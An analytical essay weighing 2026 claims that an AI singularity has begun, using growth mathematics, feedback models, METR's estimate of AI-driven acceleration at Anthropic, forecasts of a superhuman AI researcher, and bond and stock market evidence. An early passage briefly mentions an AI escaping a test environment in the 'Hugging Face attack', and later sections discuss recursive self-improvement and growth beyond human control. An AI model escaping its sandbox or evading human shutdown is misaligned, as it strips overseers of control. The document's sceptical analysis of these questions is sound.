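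Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, popularized the term with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Kurzweil expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and people to merge with computers around 2045, which is still 19 years away. In a TIME interview that Marcus cites, Kurzweil said brain-to-computer interfaces would make people "much smarter". Brain implants let some paralyzed people move a cursor or speak through a computer, but they haven't made anyone smarter.

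In Altman's version, the singularity happens gradually, with AI gaining one ability after another while daily life carries on. That description fits 2026, but it would also fit any other good year for AI, such as 2016, when an AI beat one of the world's best Go players, so it can't show that 2026 is special. The press linked Altman's and Musk's July statements to the Hugging Face attack, but escaping a test environment is different from building a better AI.

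As far as Marcus knew, nobody else had asked the executives what they meant by "singularity". The missing definitions matter because a vague claim can suggest Good's explosion when the facts behind it fit only Altman's gradual change. Marcus checked the claim against several definitions, including growth "beyond human control", and found that none was met, since people can still switch the systems off. He also pointed to companies that cut staff because of AI and later rehired, but none of these definitions mentions jobs. He doubts that there will ever be a single moment people call the singularity, and is confident it won't come this decade. But he wrote that before METR's estimate, which should make anyone less confident about the date.

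### The mathematical meaning

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having a finite value. Suppose A is the ability of AI systems, and better systems improve faster:

dA/dt = A^p

The left side is how fast ability rises, and p describes how strongly ability feeds back into progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate as a fraction, A^(p − 1). If p is below 1, percentage growth slows as A rises. If p is 1, it stays constant, which is exponential growth. If p is above 1, it keeps rising and A reaches infinity in a finite time. The table starts each case at A = 1.

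| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | Infinite |

With p = 1.5, the solution is A = 1 ÷ (1 − t/2)^2, which becomes infinite at t = 2 because the bracket reaches zero. For any p above 1, A becomes infinite after 1 ÷ (p − 1) time units, so at p = 1.1 it would take ten units. This formula is a simple case of a bound that Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) give in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*.

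The three curves are hard to tell apart at first. At t = 0.5 the highest value is only 14% above the lowest, and tests of AI ability have a much larger margin of error than that.

An exponential curve has no special point at which anyone could have "entered" a singularity. If ability doubles every year, a chart from 2016 to 2026 looks flat until about 2022 and then bends sharply upward. On a chart that runs to 2036, the first decade looks flat and the bend moves to about 2032. The bend comes from the scale of the chart, because the doubling time is one year everywhere on the curve.

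When p is above 1, the curve ends at a special date, when ability would become infinite. Ability is finite at every moment before that date, so nobody could be "in" this kind of singularity either. Neither curve has a point that matches Altman's phrase "past the event horizon".

### Why real systems don't reach infinity

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, isn't sure that anyone who works on these models believes a real quantity will become infinite. They use the equation because it may fit the data for a while, as an exponential curve fits the early spread of a disease. Ord quotes Kurzweil, who found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

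Ord's main argument concerns generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI to its improved successor. Companies design, train and test a model before using it to build the next, whereas the equation above treats progress as continuous. A finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity, so a singularity requires infinitely many generations within a finite period. That is possible only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough.

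Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Because they run on those computers, they then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. After four years the speed is infinite. But if no doubling can take less than three months, because chips take time to make, the first four doublings take three years and nine months. After that, growth is exponential, with speed rising sixteenfold every year but never becoming infinite.

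Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. Ord considers this the most likely kind of explosion, if one happens. He thinks progress might move from exponential growth at human speed to much steeper exponential growth at machine speed, then level off. Training data, the design of neural networks or the physics of silicon chips could each limit this growth. Jafari and colleagues add electric power, cooling and memory bandwidth, which operators already measure.

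Some measures could go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. An AI that never failed at METR's kind of task would have an infinite time horizon, but this would only mean that its success rate had reached 100%. The AI might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

Even with these limits, progress could still be too fast to manage. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, every year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

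### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Economists estimate p by splitting the feedback into two opposing effects:

speed of progress = researchers^λ × A^(1 − β)

In this equation, A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it can do per chip. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A. The exponent p is then 1 + λ − β, so growth explodes if λ is larger than β. For example, p is 1.2 if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, but if those values are swapped, p is 0.8 and the growth rate falls over time.

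Past progress gives a rough estimate of λ ÷ β. When progress has been steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If each year efficiency had doubled and research effort had grown by 50%, the ratio would be about 1.7, and full automation would set off an explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it. In that model, the first AI able to fully automate AI development could lead to dramatically better systems within months, even without more chips.

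This method has at least two weaknesses. It credits human researchers with some progress that came from having more chips to experiment with each year. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also argues that running more research at the same time may help less than the simple model assumes. If the design of a tenth experiment depends on the result of the ninth, even a million AI researchers have to wait for the ninth to finish.

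*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out another problem, that the standard model treats researchers as interchangeable. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Because that is hard to believe, the paper separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them. If AI can't do some necessary task, making it more efficient at the others helps less and less.

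*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to the whole economy. Better software speeds up research on chips and other technologies, and a richer economy can spend more on research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together overcome the rising difficulty of research. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if automation advances quickly enough.

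"Singularity" here has its mathematical meaning, and the six years start only once software research is fully automated. Still, the result shows that projected growth depends heavily on including the loop. The Anthropic growth scenarios, which Korinek also helped write, leave it out and reach about 15% growth at most.

AI can speed up AI research without causing runaway growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a single number, much like the reproduction number of a disease, to compare the strength of this feedback with the rising difficulty of research. Suppose an AI makes research 10% faster, and each gain leads to another 0.8 times as large. The gains are 10, 8, 6.4 points and so on, and their total approaches 50 points. If each gain is instead 1.2 times as large as the last, they are 10, 12, 14.4 points and keep growing. The number can also be below 1 at every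 company but above 1 for the industry, because companies learn from one another. Data from one company might therefore not reveal runaway growth across the industry.

Nobody has a reliable value for this number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves two of the hardest questions to future work: how to model research judgment, and what research yields when growth is no longer steady. The second gap is serious because estimates from historical data assume steady growth, which automation would end.

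### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Anthropic's report gives unusually detailed figures from inside an AI lab. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

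In March, 130 research staff estimated how much more they produced with Anthropic's newest model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging such effects, and this one has similar problems. In August the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compared estimates of how much AI speeds up work:

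- 1.04 to 1.2 times, from METR's experiment with programmers, which METR thinks was biased downward
- 1.7 times for all AI research labor, from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt
- 2 times for coding, from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project
- 4 times, from Anthropic's staff.

Coding is also only one part of research. Suppose it takes ten weeks to test an idea: four to write the code, four to run experiments on shared chips, and two to interpret the results and choose what to try next. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, each test takes 6.5 weeks, so researchers test ideas about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, they would test ideas only about 1.7 times as fast.

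Faster coding also increases demand for chips. If researchers can prepare eight experiments in the time one used to take, but have only enough chips to run two, the other six have to wait. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that limited computing power and training data may slow software progress. Making and running more chips requires new factories and power stations, which take years to build. A company can also move chips from serving customers to research, but it then loses revenue.

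AI can partly overcome this limit by reducing the computing each experiment needs. Anthropic gives every new model the same code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. If AI could speed up the laboratory's main training runs that much, the laboratory could do much more with the same chips. But engineers have presumably already removed most of the obvious waste from code that costs millions of dollars to run.

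The remaining human task is to decide which experiments get the chips. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would do next. Its best model beat the person's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. The improvement is more informative than either percentage, because both overstate AI's judgment compared with people's. Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, and it used another copy of Claude to judge the answers.

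In another experiment, AI agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

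Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up progress even without good research judgment, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is plausible, but Anthropic also says that such work depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run and how fast, so computing power would still limit the speed of progress.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

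METR tried to measure progress rather than the work that goes into it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on model performance, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used free Claude tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

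The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. It then guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the current acceleration. The last column of the table applies that share by raising each result to the power of 0.8, so a doubling becomes an increase by a factor of about 1.7.

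| Estimate | Speed of progress compared with before | Part due to AI, at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) | 1.7 times (1.2 to 2.4) |
| Anthropic's capabilities index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 1.7 times (1.4 to 2.3) |
| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 1.1 to 2.3 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |

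This is the best evidence yet that AI is speeding up AI research, because METR looked at results instead of asking people how productive they felt. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. If a shortage of chips had already cancelled out the benefit of faster coding, progress should hardly have sped up.

The 80% is much less certain. METR thinks that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025 and that its guess for the current period could be well off. If AI caused only half of the doubling, it would have contributed a factor of 1.4. METR also doesn't know why its result falls to 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

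Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. Even the people who saw the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the doubling may not apply to messier work.

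Whether progress is faster than exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a given player. We therefore can't infer the value of p from a doubling on a capabilities index. Such a doubling would fit Ord's transition from human speed to machine speed, but also a single jump followed by steady progress.

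Anthropic defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as expected or observed progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI a plausible cause. Its stock market filing said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted parts. METR's central estimate supports her view, though a true figure of 1.3 would fall well short of the threshold. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

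### From a doubling to forecasts for 2027

Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used it to move the AI Futures Project's forecasts much earlier. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of their scenario *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before this update, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, and he gave such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

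Speeding up overall progress 1.7 times takes more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. If labor and computing power mattered equally and computing power stayed the same, employees would have to become 1.7^2, or about 2.9, times as productive. That is below the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported but far above METR's experimental results from early 2026.

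Lifland and colleagues tried several methods:

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgment | July to September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own productivity gain | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI automates research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend AI's rising effect on software research | July to December 2027 |
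| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software alone can cause an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, limited to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods draw on evidence from Anthropic, so an error in that evidence would affect many of them. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the full model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4%. To get the February date, Lifland and colleagues kept only the few runs that had produced this speed-up. If the model's structure is wrong, those runs may be no better a guide than the ones they discarded. They say that the model was wrong and that they don't yet know why. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they want the industry to pause.

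Extrapolating the speed-up itself is even less reliable. One version of the group's calculation also assumes that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May 2026. The multiplier would then have grown from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November, a factor of 1.42. If it kept growing by that factor every six months, it would reach 3.4 in November 2027. But the gain above normal speed would have grown from 0.2 to 0.7, a factor of 3.5, and if that rate continued instead, the multiplier would reach 9.6 by the same date. Two data points are not enough to tell which method is better.

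METR saw no sign of bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) emphasizes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). This matters because most arguments against an explosion rely on bottlenecks. But many bottlenecks might not be visible yet at a twofold speed-up. In the ten-week example, coding takes up much of the cycle at first, but once it takes almost no time, experiments and judgment make up nearly all of the cycle.

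### Clark's argument that 2026 brought convincing evidence

Clark's IMF lecture contains the fullest argument that the singularity has begun. He starts from a long decline in research productivity. For half a century, countries have employed more and more researchers, and new ideas have become harder to find. AI can reverse this, he argues, because it can do part of the researchers' work. It has already transformed software, and Anthropic's researchers write almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He expects the same to happen in science and robotics, and sees the first signs in 2026:

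- in mathematics, AI systems supplied core insights for solving long-open problems
- in biology, researchers used AI to design viruses from scratch and find drug candidates
- in robotics, AI systems increasingly operate laboratory equipment by themselves.

He is most impressed that the same general model did the work in most of these cases, and he concludes that science as a whole will speed up.

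The mathematical examples are convincing, and they became more so after the lecture, with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The examples from biology and robotics are further from a result, since an AI-designed drug, for instance, still has to pass trials.

His argument also lacks a measure of research productivity. To show that AI has reversed the decline, he would need to show more results per researcher or per dollar, such as more approved drugs for the same spending. The tenfold rise in code doesn't show this, and neither does a list of impressive discoveries without a count of comparable ones from earlier years.

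Under Good's definition, the singularity has not begun, and Clark's own forecasts imply as much. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May he gave a chance of at least 60% that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. He therefore still placed that step in the future a few months before he announced that the singularity was here.

Clark quotes Vinge, but what he describes does not meet Vinge's definition of a singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded". In the same lecture, Clark used an economic model to estimate American GDP in 2030, so he still trusts a model to describe the economy four years ahead. None of his evidence bears on Kurzweil's merger of people and machines. All of it fits Altman's gradual version, but so would evidence from any year of rapid progress. The mathematical meaning requires accelerating growth. A growth rate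 can't be calculated from a list of discoveries, and Nordhaus's economic tests show no such acceleration in national output.

Clark's later definition, progress that outruns people's ability to make sense of it, fits his evidence best. Researchers could measure this in mathematics by recording how long specialists take to understand each new AI proof, and whether the delay is growing. Until someone does that, his claim is the impression of a well-informed observer who, as he acknowledges, is helping to cause what he describes. The evidence from 2026 does support the narrower claims that AI can now do original mathematics at the highest level and that it is probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic.

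### What laboratories could publish

AI companies already hold most of the data that could settle how strong the feedback is. In March, Clark (2026) argued in *Import AI 448* that people need such measurements to have any warning of recursive self-improvement or any hope of governing it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* makes visibility into the automation of AI research its first priority. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report generation times, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

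The most useful figures would give different results depending on whether AI is driving the acceleration.

| What a laboratory could publish | If AI feedback is growing | If something else explains the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in ability for a fixed amount of computing power | Rises faster with each generation | Steady, with progress coming from more chips |
| Time from starting one model to using it to build the next | Keeps falling | Roughly constant |
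| Research results per experiment | Rise as AI chooses more of the experiments | Flat or falling |
| Speed of teams with the newest model and teams with an older one | The gap widens with each new model | Little difference |

The comparison of teams would be the strongest evidence, because a laboratory could assign the newest model at random. It could, for example, take 40 research projects, give half of them its best model and the other half the previous year's, and allow every project the same number of chip-hours. If the first group reached its goals in half the time, a larger staff or more computing power could not explain the difference. The test would slow the company's research somewhat, but far less than taking AI away from everyone would.

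Jafari and colleagues propose estimating p by plotting the logarithm of the speed of improvement against the logarithm of ability and measuring the slope. A slope that stayed above 1 for several generations would favor an explosion, and one below 1 would count against it. Ord warns that no such measurement can be final, because the slope could change later and results near 1 are too noisy to interpret. He would also look at how the slope is changing and how much further generation times could fall.

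Much of this would reveal little to competitors, though Anthropic's worry about helping them is reasonable. A company could publish each quantity as an index, with its 2024 value set to 100, which would show whether progress per chip was accelerating without revealing how the company achieved it. It could also release figures a year late, or let outside evaluators publish the results of a test whose details stay secret. Because companies can benefit from one another's advances, at least three or four of the leading ones would have to report in the same format.

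## What asset prices reveal, and who profits from large claims

Investors lose money if they misjudge AI, so bond and share prices provide a forecast that doesn't rely on what laboratories report about themselves. In late 2026, US government bonds yield far less than they would if investors confidently expected growth of 15% a year. AI companies' share prices are high, but possibly for reasons largely unrelated to national growth. The executives who make the largest claims also profit when others believe them, which makes their word weaker evidence but doesn't make the claims false.

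### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in a few years have little reason to save now, and some would rather borrow against their future income. With fewer lenders and more borrowers, real interest rates (rates after inflation) go up. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in an online post in January 2023, which they turned into the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* later that year. They used a standard formula:

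r = ρ + g/σ

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ (rho) is people's impatience, including the chance that they won't live to spend their savings.
- g is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person.
- σ (sigma) is how willing people are to let their spending vary from year to year.

(The 2023 post has σ × g as the last term, because its σ is the inverse of this one.)

If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 15% gives 16%. Economists disagree about σ, but the increase would also be large if σ were 2 (from 2% to 8.5%) or 0.5 (from 5% to 31%).

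If Hassabis is right, a buyer of ten-year bonds should also expect growth to average roughly 15% a year. A bond bought at the end of 2026 would cover three years of ordinary growth and then, if AGI arrives at the start of 2030, seven years of the 21% growth that his sevenfold rise requires.

The prospect of extinction would raise rates too, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. A 2% yearly risk adds about two percentage points through ρ. People in Malawi saved more when a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy there, which supports this part of the argument. Low real rates therefore count against the idea that investors expect either an AI boom or an AI catastrophe soon.

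### What bonds yield now

Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) are US government bonds whose value rises with consumer prices, so their yields are real interest rates. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the 16% in the example.

The real yield on 10-year TIPS has risen a lot, from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 1.843% at an auction in November 2025 and 2.438% in July 2026. *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%* (Enna, 2026) reports that the July yield was the highest at auction for this term since October 2008.

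Investors may also think fast growth is possible but unlikely, and small probabilities have surprisingly little effect on yields. With the same settings, a promise of $1 in ten years is worth 74 cents today if growth will be 2%, and 23 cents if it will be 15%. An investor who gives the boom a 10% chance would pay 69 cents, which raises the yield only from about 3% to 3.7%. The effect is small because an extra dollar is worth more to her if the boom doesn't happen and she isn't rich.

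| Chance of 15% growth for ten years | Real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 16.0% |

If growing belief in such a boom explained the whole rise in yields since 2022, investors would now give it about a one-in-six chance. That is an upper estimate, because other things have also pushed yields up.

Historical data suggest a more modest interpretation. Chow and colleagues found that higher real yields in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to come before faster growth. Their fitted line predicts growth of 2.6% a year from the 1.6% yield of 2022. Extending the line to a yield of 2.91% gives growth of about 4% a year, close to one Industrial Revolution in a decade. But they warned against taking the line seriously, because the data cover only a few decades and four similar countries.

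### Whether AI explains the rise in yields

Yields can also rise because borrowers are competing for money. Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, linked the highest real yields in over a decade to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. If AI companies are the cause, yields carry some information about expected growth. Firms borrow to build data centers they expect to be profitable, but this reflects only a few firms' expectations about their own profits.

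The economist Robin Brooks argues in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026) that data on national saving point overwhelmingly to the government's budget deficit as the cause of higher bond yields. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), he treats the sharp fall in AI shares in early November as a natural experiment. If AI building had been driving yields up, they should have fallen too, but they hardly moved.

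One week is little evidence, and yields moved the other way in an earlier episode. On 15 October the ordinary ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points despite two reports of higher-than-expected inflation. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributed the fall to worries about AI. Central bank policy also makes AI's effect harder to isolate. Ten central banks were planning to raise rates in December, according to MarketWatch's *Bond yields are flashing the warning that preceded the 2008 crash* (2026). The Stanford tracker's mild reading for real interest rates is therefore hard to attribute to AI.

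### Why a boom might not show up in bonds

The formula assumes that everyone shares in the growth. If AI makes shareholders rich while most workers lose income, workers would save more, which could keep rates down. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model of this, and its abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

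Chow and colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that rich people's wish to spend more now would dominate, because asset prices mostly reflect the choices of people with a lot of money. Maresca answers that those people hold shares, while others set the price of safe bonds. Yet a year earlier, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) had reached the opposite result. In that model, households' wealth when advanced AI arrives determines how much AI labor they control. They all try to accumulate wealth beforehand, which pushes interest rates much higher.

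Another objection, made in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth can take different forms. In some models, growth consists largely of new kinds of goods. People may then keep saving for things they can't buy yet, such as a treatment that doubles healthy life, so interest rates need not rise.

These objections weaken the bond evidence considerably. Low yields are still evidence against a boom that most people expect to share in, but they can't rule out one whose gains go to a few people.

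### How bonds moved when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how yields changed around AI news, so they didn't have to explain the level of yields. Their July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked yields for up to six weeks on either side of each release and used a regression to separate the effects of releases that came close together. Then they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years to see how often chance would produce an equally large change.

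Yields fell after the release, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the decline lasted about six weeks. In a comparison of the three weeks before and after the release, chance would produce such a result about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds. With six weeks on either side, the figure is 13%, which is too high to rule out chance.

Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast future events, to judge whether each release had made general AI seem closer or further away. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases when forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier. They did not change significantly around the other 13, when forecasters moved the date later. So investors seem to react to AI progress, but yields move in the opposite direction from the one the simple formula predicts for a boom.

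Taken literally, the simplest model implies that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations:

- AI shifts wealth away from the people who buy safe bonds, as in Maresca's 2026 model.
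- AI makes rich households richer, and they save much of the gain, which pushes rates down.
- AI growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), suggest.

The last explanation, that investors came to see the government as safer, has the least support. If it were right, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around the releases, but it showed no clear pattern. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that yields fell when companies released closed models but rose when they released open ones, which anyone can download and run. This gives some indirect support to the explanation based on who gains, because open models might spread the gains more widely, though he had few releases to work with.

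The size of the effect is also open to doubt. If each release had permanently lowered yields by 0.1 points, 30 releases would have lowered them by 3 points. But real yields were slightly higher in November 2025 than at the end of 2022. Either something else pushed yields up by about 3 points, or most of the declines faded after the study's six weeks.

### Why high share prices are weaker evidence

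A bond pays a fixed amount, so its price depends mainly on how much people value future money. A share's price also depends on the company's profits, which can rise even if the economy doesn't grow. If an AI company takes $50 billion a year in profit away from advertising agencies and software firms, its shares rise sharply, but the economy may be no larger.

Fast economic growth can lower share prices. A company that pays out $40 billion a year, rising by 4% annually, is worth $1 trillion to investors who require a return of 8%. If a boom raises interest rates and investors require 10%, the company is worth $667 billion unless its payments also grow faster.

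Investors may also buy AI shares because they fear AI will reduce their income. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden advance in AI that makes total consumption 50% larger but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. Meanwhile, AI companies' dividends more than triple. Their shares therefore work as insurance, and investors will pay a high price for them because they pay most when their owners' incomes have fallen.

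If the yearly chance of this event is 0.1%, AI shares in the model trade at 10.4 times their dividends and other shares at 9.8 times. At 1%, the multiples rise to 26.5 and 13.3. A high price for AI shares could therefore reflect a small probability of something most people would dislike, rather than investors expecting broad prosperity.

Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper. He says one of its results, about when households would want to block AI development, is wrong as stated. The error doesn't affect the share-price argument, which is a useful illustration but relies on assumed numbers and on ordinary investors being unable to buy into private AI companies. If Chen is right, the premium should shrink when those companies list on the stock market, though investors still couldn't buy shares in companies that don't exist yet.

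Finally, investors may be wrong, in either direction. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, which left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and new limits on data centers.

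In those same two months, the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted and METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Investors were marking down AI companies while AI was improving faster than ever. Neither this fall in prices nor the earlier rise shows whether large claims about AI are true.

Later that month, the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank said share prices were still "stretched" on some measures and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

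Circular financing can make demand look larger than it is. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, and its shares may rise, but no outside customer has paid for anything. Both companies will lose money unless users later pay enough for the laboratory's services.

### What the companies earn and what they have promised to spend

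AI companies need unusually large amounts of outside money. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) give the latest results. The OpenAI spending figure is the target the company gave investors in February 2026, after Altman spoke of $1.4 trillion over eight years.

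| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over a year | About 12-fold | Almost 3-fold |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Planned or promised spending | About $895 billion in commitments | About $600 billion on computing by 2030 |

OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned, and Anthropic about $1.03. Anthropic's commitments equal roughly 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It can meet them only if revenue keeps growing very fast or investors keep supplying money, and both are more likely if people expect AI to transform the economy. The revenue is also evidence of demand, since few companies have grown twelvefold in a year from a base of over a billion dollars a quarter.

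Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, nine days after Clark told the IMF that the singularity was here. Clark and the other six founders own large stakes. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The pledge reduces their personal gain, but the remaining 20% is still a fortune, and they also care about the company's success.

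Musk has the most direct interest in such claims. He announced the singularity in the week of an xAI funding round. In February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, absorbed xAI in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX has since listed its shares, so its investors now fund xAI's work as well as the rocket business.

Elon Musk has said that Tesla, his car company, will be one of the companies to make AGI. Tesla was worth roughly $1.5 trillion in early 2026, about 16 times its yearly revenue, although revenue had fallen 3% in 2025 and deliveries 9%, according to Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will ‘make AGI’ after years of wrong AI predictions* (2026). Electrek is openly hostile to Musk, but those figures come from Tesla's own results. Such a price is hard to justify for a shrinking car business, so investors must be paying for robots and self-driving cars. In November 2025, shareholders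 approved a pay plan that could give Musk shares worth about $1 trillion if Tesla's market value reaches $8.5 trillion and the company meets other targets.

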